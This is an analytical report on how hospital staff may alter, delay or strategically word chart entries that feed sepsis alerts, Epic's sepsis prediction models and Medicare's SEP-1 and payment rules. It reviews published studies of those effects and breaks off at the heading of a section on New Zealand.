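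Staff may also hold back in interviews. A nurse can lose her job for recording a false vital sign, and interviewees often attribute risky behaviour to other people. The nurse who told Hope and colleagues about the setting that stopped the clock said that "some people" used it. Her account is credible but second-hand, and the study cannot show how many of her colleagues used the setting. In 11 of the 18 studies that O'Neill and colleagues synthesised, the researchers had not considered how their relationship with participants might affect the answers.

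Watching staff avoids some of these problems, but staff may act differently when they know they are being watched. When a nurse realised that Ede and colleagues were interested in early warning scores, she tapped a doctor on the shoulder and told him about a few abnormal readings. The researchers took this as reporting done mainly to satisfy the rules. She might not have mentioned the readings if nobody had been watching.

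For these reasons, the absence of confessions about sepsis alerts is weak evidence that nobody tampers with them. Actual confessions deserve more weight, since people rarely invent their own misconduct. But the 79 emergency nurses' answers cannot be used to estimate what share of recorded breathing rates is false, because they do not include a count of readings. The Oxford researchers who studied temperatures of 36.0 °C could estimate how often staff entered a false value, but not why. The two kinds of evidence come from different countries and concern different vital signs, so neither can fill the gap in the other.

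### Readings that arrive late

An accurate reading can also fail to help if it reaches the software too late. *Vital Signs Documentation Quality Improvement Project*, a 2026 poster by Lofgren, Rubino and fellow nurses at a children's hospital in Chicago, distinguishes two habits. Back charting is recording a reading some time after taking it, and batch charting is entering several past readings together. Both delay the information that the hospital's decision-support software needs.

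Suppose a nurse takes readings at two, three and four o'clock and enters them all at 4:15. The finished chart shows hourly checks, but the software received no readings from that afternoon until 4:15. If a developer later tests an alert on this chart using the times of measurement instead of the times of entry, the test will show a warning at two o'clock that the alert could not have given.

Lofgren and colleagues measured the share of late entries before and after a training campaign that reached 97 percent of nurses. They counted an entry as late after 15 minutes in the emergency department and after 60 minutes elsewhere.

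| Unit and method of entry | Late in January 2024 (one week) | Late in January 2026 (whole month) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department, from a monitor | 31.7% | 18.5% |
| Emergency department, by hand | 6.3% | 1.7% |
| Seven inpatient units, from a monitor | 17.0–31.1% | 12.4–20.4% |
| Seven inpatient units, by hand | 5.1–27.7% | 3.1–13.1% |

Readings from monitors usually entered the record later than those entered by hand. Nurses can pull monitor readings into the record remotely, so they can leave the task until they have time. Automatic measurement therefore doesn't guarantee a prompt alert if a person still has to send the result. Every unit improved over the two years, but the hospital had no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed. The nurses had received no formal training on prompt charting before the campaign, so much of the delay probably came from habit rather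 than a wish to hold back alerts.

*An observational study of the effects of a clinical nurse specialist* (Drahnak, 2018) is the study closest to the subject of sepsis alerts. At a 493-bed American hospital, a reminder appeared when recorded vital signs and laboratory results met the SIRS criteria. Drahnak surveyed 205 nurses, 42 percent of those eligible. About half said that staff entered vital signs while measuring them, and a quarter said that staff usually wrote them on paper first. In intensive care, monitors often recorded vital signs automatically, but a nurse had to confirm the readings before they entered the permanent record. Drahnak concluded that such habits could delay the reminder, though the survey did not measure delays.

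Forty percent of the nurses estimated that three quarters of the sepsis reminders were false or irrelevant. Two thirds said that they "seldom" or "some of the time" chose an answer that let them continue charting without reassessing the patient or consulting a physician. They were admitting to dismissing alerts, not to altering the data behind them.

But the answers to the reminder were also entries in the record, and in the hospital's redesigned version a nurse's answer affected whether the reminder kept appearing. "Provider notified" locked it for all users for 48 hours, while "Attempted to notify provider" did not lock it. A nurse who had phoned a doctor twice without getting through would therefore keep seeing the reminder if she answered truthfully. If she claimed to have reached the doctor, she could silence it for the whole team, at least until new readings met the criteria and prompted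 another. Drahnak does not report that anyone did this.

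## Sepsis models that read clinicians' own actions

Some sepsis models use clinician-action inputs, such as orders, tests and treatments, which record what a clinician did rather than the patient's physiology. A doctor who orders antibiotics therefore changes the patient's score as well as their care, and can raise the score without recording anything false or late.

Clinicians' actions end up as model inputs because they predict sepsis well. In the records used to train a model, doctors who suspected sepsis had often ordered blood cultures, a lactate test or antibiotics before the diagnosis appeared in the chart, so training gives those orders weight. When a doctor on a live ward examines a patient, suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score rises at its next update and triggers an alert for the sepsis she already suspects.

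In an invented example, an alert fires at a score of 6. A patient's vital signs and laboratory results add up to 5, and an antibiotic order adds 2. The order sets off the alert, although the patient's condition has not changed. It would also set off the alert if a surgeon placed it routinely to prevent infection after a hip operation, even if nobody suspected sepsis.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-studied case is the sepsis model that Epic Systems released in 2018. Epic had 42 percent of the American acute-care market for electronic records in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The original version of the model is a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The penalty keeps the weights small during training. Epic suggests that hospitals set the alert threshold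 between 5 and 8.

*Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues, 2023) describes how Epic built its sepsis model. The company used 405,000 patient encounters from three health care organisations between 2013 and 2015, and counted an encounter as sepsis if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis. The model therefore learned to predict which patients would end up with the code, and patients whose sepsis nobody recognised would usually not have one. Its inputs cover age and other personal details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, procedures and medications, including orders for common classes of antimicrobial drugs.

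By most accounts, the model updates each patient's score every 15 minutes, though one account puts it at 20. Outside researchers have called its workings secret, but Epic told Fierce Healthcare that administrators at customer hospitals can see the full formula and inputs (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*).

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's medical centre. They report an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.63. This means that when a patient with sepsis was paired with one without, the model gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

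At a threshold of 6, the model set off alerts in 18 percent of hospitalisations and still missed 67 percent of sepsis cases. It also added little to what doctors were already doing. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it identified only 183 who had not received timely antibiotics.

The AUROC was much lower than Epic had reported. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis and its onset differently. A diagnosis code applies to the whole hospital stay. If a developer counts every score from that stay, a high score on Wednesday looks like a success even if doctors started treatment on Monday.

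### Before the first order

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the timing matters, using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. For each patient with sepsis, the study compared when the record first met the sepsis criteria with when clinicians first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85 percent of sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the record met the criteria.

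They then took the highest score in each hospitalisation twice, first from all the scores and then from only the earlier ones. The last two columns of the table use the hospital's alert threshold of 6.

| Scores included | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
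| Only those before both the criteria and the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The fall from 0.87 to 0.62 is unsurprising, since a patient who already has sepsis is easier to recognise. The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 matters more here because the model ranked patients no better than chance before a clinician had acted. Four out of five sepsis cases had not reached the alert threshold by then. The university announced the result under the headline *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions*.

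Performance fell most, to 0.53, when Kamran and colleagues used only scores from before the blood culture order. It hardly changed, at 0.61, when they used only scores from before the fluid order. Doctors may order a blood culture when they strongly suspect infection, but give fluids for many reasons. But tests also tend to come earlier than treatment, which makes prediction before a test harder for any model.

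Discarding later scores also removes information about the patient. At the time of the first order, the record held a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders, compared with 79 when the patient met the sepsis criteria. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, personal details and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, which suggests that much of the Epic model's fall of 0.15 came from having less data, collected earlier. The difference of 0.06 between the two falls is only a rough guide to how much the Epic model depended on clinicians' actions.

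The study is therefore strong evidence that the original model gave Michigan's doctors little useful warning before they acted, but weaker evidence that its use of orders as inputs was the reason.

Schertz and colleagues studied 60,507 admissions to five North Carolina hospitals to see whether the model reached its threshold before clinicians acted. Because an antimicrobial order inflates the score by an unknown amount, they tried to keep the order inputs from affecting their results by setting time zero 15 minutes before the first order for antimicrobials or blood cultures. If a doctor ordered antibiotics at 2:00 pm, for example, the model had to reach the threshold by 1:45, the time of the previous update.

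At a threshold of 8, it did so in 20 percent of the 1,324 admissions with confirmed sepsis not due to Covid-19. In another 65 percent it reached the threshold later, and in 15 percent it never did. Kamran and colleagues also found 20 percent in Michigan, although they used a different threshold and definition of sepsis. Measured over whole admissions, the model detected 85 percent of all sepsis cases, including those due to Covid-19.

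The SIRS criteria were positive by time zero in 43 percent of the confirmed cases, but they were also positive at some point in 58 percent of admissions without sepsis, compared with 27 percent for the model. The comparison may also favour SIRS because four of the five hospitals had a SIRS-based alert in the emergency department, which may have prompted some of the orders that defined time zero.

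### Hospitals and a pandemic

A score can also change because the patients or the hospital's routines change. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study in which the original model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Ordering habits could add to such differences. If one emergency department takes blood cultures from everyone with a fever and another takes them only when a doctor is worried, a culture order is much weaker evidence about the patient's condition in the first department. A model that gives the order the same weight in both departments cannot account for that difference.

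The start of the Covid-19 pandemic changed patients and routines within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted how many patients would have triggered an alert each day at a threshold of 6. Three weeks before their first Covid-19 case, the hospitals averaged 10,159 patients a day, and 953 (9 percent) triggered alerts. Three weeks after it, they averaged 6,634 patients a day, but 1,363 (21 percent) triggered alerts. The University of Michigan switched off its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many.

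Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, leaving fewer relatively healthy patients, but this cannot account for the whole rise. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the alert rate only to 14 percent (953 daily alerts among 6,634 patients). The other 410 alerts a day must have come from a change in the remaining patients or their care. The researchers point to these patients being sicker on average. Doctors may also have ordered more cultures and antibiotics for people with fever and breathing trouble, which would have raised scores further, but the study did not examine orders. It also did not measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

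An analyst looking for strategic behaviour in the model's alert counts from that spring would have found a sudden 43 percent increase with an innocent explanation.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by earlier ones. Hospitals can train it on their own records. Epic also changed the training target from a diagnosis code to the Sepsis-3 definition. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using this version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

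*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test, covering 227,091 encounters in four American health systems, each with a locally trained version of the model. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. It fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the analysis included only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. In patients whom the model correctly flagged before that order, the median warning time ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the health systems.

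These figures are not directly comparable with Kamran and colleagues' 0.47, because the new study included people who went home from the emergency department, whom a model can easily distinguish from patients with sepsis. The earlier study covered only inpatients. Wong, Currey and colleagues also ran the original model on the same encounters, where its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version did better at every site, including before clinicians had acted, but the improvement is smaller than a comparison of 0.47 with 0.90 suggests.

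Hospitals still have to choose thresholds carefully. To detect 60 percent of sepsis cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. At those thresholds, between 13 and 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version silently at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, so its scores could not influence care. Across 198,494 encounters, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89. They report no significant loss of performance when they used only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis. This was almost inevitable for blood cultures and antibiotics, because the study dated the onset of Sepsis-3 from the first culture or antibiotic, and its main analysis had therefore already left out nearly all scores from after that point. The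 0.89 is encouraging because it describes the model's performance before either action.

Using only scores from before the first lactate order reduced the AUROC to 0.75. The area under the precision-recall curve, which rises when sepsis is more common among the patients studied, increased from 0.24 to 0.38. This suggests that the restricted analysis covered a sicker group, in which patients with and without sepsis look more alike. The AUROC was also 0.75 among all patients admitted through the emergency department, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the model was relying on the lactate order.

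Clinicians' actions still affect the new version, whose inputs include medication administration and procedures, according to Dutta and colleagues. Epic gives full details of the model only to its customers, so outsiders cannot easily check whether those medications include antibiotics. A nurse's record that a drug was given is harder to use strategically than an order, which a doctor can enter and cancel without treating the patient.

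The new version also needs a complete blood count, a routine test that includes the white cell count. On Epic's advice, Wong, Currey and colleagues discarded scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, because those scores were too variable. This excluded 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. A patient's early score can depend on how quickly someone orders the test and the laboratory completes it.

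The least favourable recent result is in a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They tested the new version without local training on 31,951 hospitalisations in Massachusetts. The AUROC was 0.86 when they judged each patient by the highest relevant score. It was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, when they checked hour by hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The hourly test is closer to what a nurse experiences, because she has to decide whether to act on the alert in front of her.

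Tuttle and colleagues then simulated a hospital that mutes each patient's alerts for eight hours after one fires, and the AUROC fell to 0.53. They think patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alert first, and the muting then blocks the useful one. Northern Light Health's 48-hour rule could have the same effect.

In a review of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, described by TechTarget, the sepsis model had an average AUROC of 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested first-generation models. This objection is fair only for hospitals that have switched to the new version.

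### An order as a lever

When a model uses clinicians' actions as inputs, doctors can easily change its score. They don't have to falsify anything, as they would with a breathing rate, because an order is a true record of what the doctor asked for, whatever the reason. In the invented example, a doctor who wants an alert can get one by ordering antibiotics, and a doctor who wants to avoid one can wait until the end of a ward round to place the order. An administrator who can read the formula can work out how many points the order adds, but a doctor at the bedside would have to learn this from experience.

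Doctors can change the score through the orders they place, but it is less clear why they would. A doctor who suspects sepsis can treat it without an alert, so she has little reason to trigger one unless it brings extra staff to the bedside. She may be more tempted to avoid an alert, especially when she wants a lactate test only as a precaution and expects a normal result. But skipping the test would also change the patient's care. None of the Epic studies looked for orders that doctors placed, delayed or withheld because of the alert.

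The same order can also have opposite effects in different software. In the original Epic model, an antibiotic order makes an alert more likely. Under UCLA Health's rule, ordering a lactate test, a blood culture, antibiotics and fluids prevented an alert. A doctor who moves between hospitals could therefore misjudge how her orders affect alerts.

If a patient's record shows an antibiotic order at 10:00 and a sepsis alert at 10:15, the doctor may have suspected sepsis, followed a surgical routine, or wanted to trigger the alert. The record looks the same in each case. The tests for strategic vital signs don't help, because they look for values clustered just below a threshold, and an order is either present or absent. Orders that doctors cancel before anyone acts on them would be a better clue, though doctors also cancel orders when they change their minds after a test result.

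### When doctors' decisions become the training labels

Even with orders removed from its inputs, a model can still reflect clinicians' decisions, because the definition of sepsis used in training can depend on them too. In the version of Sepsis-3 that Wong, Currey and colleagues used, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only after a clinician has ordered a culture and given antibiotics. A patient who dies of sepsis that nobody suspected would therefore count as not having sepsis. A model trained on these labels learns to predict which patients doctors will treat, and may learn to give low scores to patients who resemble those doctors overlook.

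Alerts can then influence the labels, which is an example of performative prediction. Suppose 100 similar patients have failing kidneys for reasons other than infection, and doctors order precautionary cultures and antibiotics for 10 of them without an alert but for 30 with one. All 100 have organ dysfunction, so the number who meet the Sepsis-3 criteria rises from 10 to 30, although none has an infection. A model retrained on these records would rate such patients as three times as likely to have sepsis, and would set off more alerts. Strategic behaviour can also affect the labels, since patients on a ward where doctors avoid ordering cultures to prevent alerts would seem to have less sepsis.

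Local training makes this problem more direct, because each hospital's model learns from its own staff's decisions. Dutta and colleagues trained their model on about 250,000 encounters from their own hospitals.

Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have changed when and how often doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, which could have made the new model look more accurate than it was. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version went live, which suggests that the switch had little effect on the labels. But all four health systems had already been using alerts from the original model, so the comparison cannot show how many patients would have met the definition of sepsis without any alerts.

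## Sepsis documentation under Medicare's quality and payment rules

In American hospitals, many of the entries that a sepsis alert uses also affect how Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, judges and pays the hospital. Medicare's quality measure, SEP-1, gives staff a reason to record sepsis late or not at all, because recording it starts the time limit for treatment. The payment system gives the hospital a reason to record sepsis more often. Sepsis appeared in more clinical notes after SEP-1 began, but the research cannot show how much of the increase came from better diagnosis, fuller notes or gaming.

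### How SEP-1 sets time zero

SEP-1 checks whether staff complete a set of treatments on time, counting from time zero, the moment at which it deems severe sepsis to have begun. According to Rhee, Train and colleagues (2025), in *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, a chart reaches time zero when it contains three things within six hours:

- a documented suspicion of infection;
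- at least two SIRS criteria;
- a sign of acute organ dysfunction, such as a systolic blood pressure below 90 mm Hg or a lactate above 2 mmol/L.

Time zero is the moment the chart meets the last of these criteria. A doctor, advanced practice nurse or physician assistant can also set it by writing "severe sepsis" in a note, regardless of the patient's vital signs. If the chart supports several times, the earliest generally counts.

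Within three hours of time zero, staff must measure lactate, take blood cultures and give antibiotics. They must also give 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight if the patient has low blood pressure or a lactate of 4 or more. If the first lactate was above 2, they must repeat the test within six hours. Septic shock requires further steps, including a documented re-examination. A case fails if staff miss any required step.

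### One note, pass or fail

Abstractors, the hospital staff or contractors who read charts for SEP-1, need a time for each mention of an infection. They use the time written beside it or, if there is none, the time the author opened the note. Quality Reporting Center's *Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2023), a training session from a Medicare contractor, gives two examples that differ mainly in when a doctor opened a note. The table adapts them, using an invented antibiotic time. In both, staff met every other requirement.

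| Event | First note opened at 15:30 | First note opened at 9:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor mentions pneumonia, with no time beside it | Counts as 15:30 | Counts as 9:00, too early to use |
| Two SIRS criteria | 16:00 | 16:00 |
| Organ dysfunction | 16:15 | 16:15 |
| Doctor mentions pneumonia again, with a time | 17:00, not needed | 17:00 |
| Time zero | 16:15 | 17:00 |
| Deadline for antibiotics | 19:15 | 20:00 |
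| Patient receives antibiotics | 19:30 | 19:30 |
| Result | Fail | Pass |

The patient gets antibiotics at the same time in both columns. The case passes if the doctor suspected pneumonia at 9:00, because that note was written more than six hours before the organ dysfunction and isn't counted. If the doctor first suspected it at 15:30, the case fails by 15 minutes.

A note can also move time zero after the deadline has passed. In another of the training examples, a patient has a fever, fast breathing and a blood pressure of 84/48 at 6:00. At 7:00, a physician assistant writes that pneumonia needs ruling out, which counts as a suspicion of infection and makes 7:00 time zero. At 7:30, the patient has a lactate of 2.5. At 21:00, a doctor writes that dehydration from poor intake caused the low blood pressure. The abstractor must now disregard the blood pressure, so the lactate becomes the first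 sign of organ dysfunction and time zero moves to 7:30. If the patient received antibiotics at 10:15, the case changes from a fail to a pass because of a note written nearly 11 hours after the antibiotics were given.

Other notes remove the case from the measure. If a chart meets all three criteria at 15:30 and a doctor writes at 18:00 that severe sepsis "has been ruled out", the hospital excludes the case. A note of "questionable severe sepsis" does not exclude it. Under the 2025 rules, described in Quality Reporting Center's *Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2025), "suspect COVID-19" excludes a case even if the test comes back negative, unless a clinician documents within six hours that the patient doesn't have it. The same rules count an order for an FDA-approved sepsis biomarker test as a suspicion of infection, whatever the result, so a doctor who orders the test to rule sepsis out can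 help start the measure's time limits for treatment.

Most of these exceptions make clinical sense, since dehydration does lower blood pressure and doctors do rule sepsis out. But a doctor who knows the rules could use them strategically without writing anything false, by choosing when to name an infection or by looking for another cause only after a missed deadline.

### Disagreement and paperwork

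Even honest abstractors often disagree about time zero. A 2026 review by Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, cites a study at three hospitals in which abstractors agreed on it in only 36 percent of cases. Pass rates also differed substantially between reviewers. A time zero that looks conveniently late is therefore weak evidence of gaming, because an honest abstractor might have chosen it too.

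Barbash, Rak and colleagues (2017) interviewed 29 hospital quality officers in 2016, within about a year of SEP-1's start, for *Hospital Perceptions of Medicare's Sepsis Quality Reporting Initiative*. Reviewing one chart took up to an hour, or several hours if sepsis developed during a long stay. No hospital had automated the whole task. Hospitals with enough money often employed full-time abstractors, who could also give staff feedback on their performance. Others often relied on outside contractors, which delayed the results.

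The officers were frustrated that a case could fail because of a missing note, although most thought SEP-1 was likely to improve outcomes. One had told doctors that a case failed because nobody had charted capillary refill, the time skin takes to regain its colour after pressure, and wondered whether the omission had made any difference to the patient. A hospital can fix such failures by teaching doctors to write down examinations they already do. The same pressure could lead a doctor to chart an examination that never happened, but quality officers would have had little reason to volunteer this to a researcher.

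Later evidence gives some support to doctors who doubt that passing SEP-1 helps patients. Rhee, Train and colleagues reviewed the charts of 590 patients at four teaching hospitals. Among patients whose care passed SEP-1, 11.9 percent died in hospital, compared with 16.1 percent of the others. After adjustment for illness and complications such as confusion or an unclear diagnosis, the odds of death were about the same in both groups, though the estimate was imprecise. Doctors who think that passing makes no difference to patients may feel less guilty about wording a note to suit the measure.

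### Notes before and after SEP-1

If SEP-1 changed what clinicians write, the change should appear in notes from around October 2015, when the measure began. *Association Between Medicare's Sepsis Reporting Policy (SEP-1) and the Documentation of a Sepsis Diagnosis* (Barbash, Davis and colleagues) looked for it in the records of 44,074 adults at 11 hospitals in one health system from 2013 to 2017. All had a suspected infection and organ dysfunction within six hours of reaching the emergency department. The researchers checked whether the words "sepsis" or "septic" appeared in clinical notes from the first two calendar days.

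Early notes mentioned sepsis for 32.2 percent of these patients just before SEP-1 began and 37.3 percent by the end of 2017. The study used an interrupted time series, which compares what happened after a policy with what the earlier trend predicted. The largest estimated effect was 4.2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.9 to 7.8).

The increase was greater among patients who did not need vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors may have become better at spotting sepsis in less obvious cases. They may also have recognised it all along but written "sepsis" only for patients in shock, until SEP-1 and their hospitals drew attention to it. Every patient in the study already had a suspected infection and organ dysfunction, which makes gaming a less plausible explanation. It also means the study could not detect a rise in unjustified sepsis diagnoses among patients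 without organ dysfunction.

More frequent diagnosis can also make care look better than it is. Suppose a hospital records sepsis in 100 patients, of whom 20 die. After a campaign, it also records sepsis in 50 milder cases, of whom 2 die. Mortality falls from 20 percent to about 15 percent, although nobody's chance of survival has changed.

Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, avoided this problem by selecting patients without using diagnoses. They included 117,510 patients at 114 hospitals who had a blood culture order, two SIRS criteria and a sign of organ dysfunction. They left out lactate because doctors were ordering the test more often, which would have revealed more organ dysfunction. From late 2013 to late 2017, the share of patients tested for lactate rose from 55 to 77 percent. Part of the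 rise coincided with SEP-1, although the estimate depended on the statistical model. The share who died in hospital or left for hospice care was 20.3 percent before SEP-1 and 20.4 percent after.

Their definition still depended on one clinical decision, whether to take a blood culture. If SEP-1 led doctors to take cultures from patients who were less ill, some of those patients would have entered the later group. Adjusting for vital signs and laboratory results reduces this problem but can't remove it.

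### What a sepsis diagnosis is worth

Medicare generally pays a hospital a single sum for each stay. *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, explains that the amount depends on the patient's diagnosis, treatment and severity of illness. Adding sepsis to a diagnosis of pneumonia can therefore raise the payment. Other diagnoses can also raise payments, and federal auditors have accused hospitals of overbilling Medicare by a billion dollars by incorrectly assigning codes for severe malnutrition (HHS-OIG, *Hospitals Overbilled Medicare $1 Billion by Incorrectly Assigning Severe Malnutrition Diagnosis Codes*).

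Medicare still recognises the older, broader SIRS definition of sepsis, which makes the diagnosis easier to justify. Under this definition, a patient with pneumonia, a temperature of 38.5 °C and a heart rate of 96 has sepsis, even if every organ is working normally. Under Sepsis-3, the same patient has only pneumonia. If a nurse had recorded the heart rate as 90, the patient would meet only one SIRS criterion and would not have sepsis under either definition. A hospital has a financial reason to want 96 recorded, but a nurse who wants to avoid an alert has a reason to record 90.

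In March 2024, the inspector general of the US health department announced a study (OEI-02-24-00230) of how hospitals bill Medicare for sepsis. HHS-OIG's *Medicare Inpatient Hospital Billing for Sepsis* (2024) refers to concerns that hospitals "may be taking advantage of this broader definition" because they have a financial incentive. The study would examine 2023 billing, compare hospitals and estimate how much the broader definition costs Medicare.

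The office expected to publish the study in the 2025 fiscal year, but it seems to remain unpublished. *HHS's Increasing Focus on Sepsis*, by the lawyers Anishchenko and Murphy (2026), still described it as forthcoming in April 2026, and HHS-OIG's *What's New* (2026) lists no sepsis billing report. In its announcement, the office raised a suspicion but did not report a finding. A hospital that applies the broader definition to accurate vital signs is following a definition that Medicare accepts, even if the result is expensive.

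A hospital could receive the higher payment for a mild case coded as sepsis without having to meet SEP-1's treatment deadlines. Hospitals review up to 20 cases a month for SEP-1, drawn from patients with a sepsis code. If an abstractor finds no organ dysfunction and no note of severe sepsis, the case is excluded from the measure.

### The rules in 2026

SEP-1 remains in force, and hospitals now have a stronger incentive to score well on it. It began as a pay-for-reporting measure, under which hospitals lose part of their annual payment increase if they fail to submit data. Rhee, Train and colleagues noted in 2025 that CMS was moving it to pay for performance, in which the score affects payment. The change applies to payments for discharges from October 2025, the start date given in the Quality Reporting Center's *Fiscal Year 2026 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program Quick Reference Guide*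 (2023).

Under this programme, CMS withholds 2 percent of a hospital's base operating payments and redistributes the money according to performance. SEP-1 is one of the safety measures that together make up a quarter of the score (Quality Reporting Center, 2024). The group therefore accounts for about 0.5 percent of base payments, and SEP-1 for only part of that. For some hospitals, the extra income from coding more patients with sepsis could easily exceed the amount tied to SEP-1.

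Six medical societies opposed the move. They recommended that CMS retire SEP-1 and judge hospitals by patient outcomes instead, according to Healio's *Q&A* (2023). CMS has kept the measure, and a notice for the Quality Reporting Center's *SEP-1 Webinar* (2026) announced training on version 5.18a in May 2026. CMS's summary of its final rule of 31 July 2026 does not list SEP-1 among the measures it is removing.

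That rule does add a sepsis measure to a separate programme, which reduces payments to hospitals with too many readmissions. The measure counts patients who return to hospital within 30 days of a sepsis stay. Hospitals will receive confidential results for two years before it affects payments in fiscal year 2030. As Anishchenko and Murphy describe the April proposal, the measure would include patients whose principal diagnosis is sepsis. Coding more mild cases as sepsis could then lower a hospital's readmission rate, unless the measure's risk adjustment fully accounts for how mild they are.

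### Recognition, documentation and gaming

A SEP-1 pass rate can rise because treatment improves or because documentation does, and the rate alone cannot be used to tell which happened. Nguyen and colleagues describe a programme in five emergency departments that combined automated monitoring, nurse navigators and remote consultations. The pass rate rose from 68.4 to 78.3 percent. The nurses may have sped up treatment, reminded doctors to write the required notes, or both.

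Researchers can test whether doctors are recognising sepsis earlier by measuring time to treatment from an event whose recorded time later notes cannot change, such as the first abnormal laboratory result. If they are, patients should receive antibiotics sooner after that result, whereas better documentation alone would increase the number of charts that mention sepsis without changing treatment times. Comparison with federal hospitals, where SEP-1 does not apply, would strengthen either finding, because a change that appeared there at the same time would probably have another cause.

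Gaming is harder to identify, but researchers could look for it by comparing patients treated just before and just after the deadline. They could calculate time zero from the chart as it stood three hours later, then select patients who received antibiotics after 2 hours 50 minutes and after 3 hours 10 minutes. The two groups should be similar, so doctors should later attribute an abnormal value to dehydration or a chronic illness about equally often in each. If they did so in 5 percent of the first group and 15 percent of the second, the missed deadline would be the most likely reason for the difference. Some of the extra notes might still be true, because a failed case prompts a closer look at the chart. Independent doctors who did not know when the patient received antibiotics could judge whether the explanations were credible.

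Comparing insurers may be the best way to test the effect of the payment incentive. Many private insurers use Sepsis-3, according to Anishchenko and Murphy, while Medicare accepts the older definition. If doctors in the same hospital diagnosed sepsis more often in Medicare patients than in equally ill privately insured patients, payment would be a plausible cause. Researchers would have to account for age and check device readings as well as the chart, because falsified vital signs would make the patients look equally ill when they were not. The inspector general planned to use claims data, which can show that some hospitals bill for sepsis unusually often but cannot alone show whether a recorded heart rate was accurate.

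### From Medicare's rules to the alert

SEP-1 led some hospitals to introduce sepsis alerts. Several quality officers interviewed by Barbash, Rak and colleagues were adding electronic or manual screening to meet its deadlines, and one hospital lowered the lactate level at which its laboratory had to notify the bedside clinician. The alert and the measure depend on many of the same chart entries. Recording a breathing rate as 20 instead of 22 can both prevent an alert and delay time zero, which gives staff two reasons to prefer the lower number.

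In one of the 2023 training examples, a nurse's note that a patient had "possible sepsis" counted as the suspicion of infection. So if an alert asks a nurse or doctor to record a suspicion of sepsis, and the patient already meets the other criteria, the answer could also start the clock. A clinician who is unsure whether the patient has sepsis may find it easier to dismiss the alert.

Notes written with SEP-1 in mind could directly affect alerts that use text from clinical notes. Nguyen and colleagues describe a model in Singapore that combined such text with structured data. A similar model in an American hospital subject to Medicare's rules would also process notes that attribute low blood pressure to dehydration. A note written at 21:00 would come too late to affect that morning's alert, but it could lower the patient's later scores, and the model could learn from it during retraining.

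Billing codes can affect an alert even if every input is accurate, because some developers use them as training labels. The original Epic model learned to predict a sepsis code, and the Singapore model used codes and intensive-care admission to define its cases. Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients aged 64 and 100 aged 66 with the same mild illness. Private insurers cover the younger group and accept only Sepsis-3, so the hospital codes 10 of those patients as having sepsis. Medicare covers the older group, and the hospital codes 25. A model trained on these records would learn that sepsis is two and a half times as common at 66 as at 64, and could set off more alerts for older patients because of who pays for their care.

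## Cases outside sepsis in which altered inputs were shown

There is good evidence that hospital staff have altered entries in records because of rules that depended on them, though nobody has shown staff falsifying a vital sign to control a sepsis alert. Staff in New Zealand recorded emergency patients as having left the department while they were still there. Staff in Germany recorded premature babies as a few grams lighter than they were, and reported dialysis that liver patients had never had. This evidence is stronger than the evidence on vital signs because it includes accounts from staff, comparisons with babies whose weight did not affect the hospital's payment, and court findings about individual patients.

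### New Zealand's six-hour target

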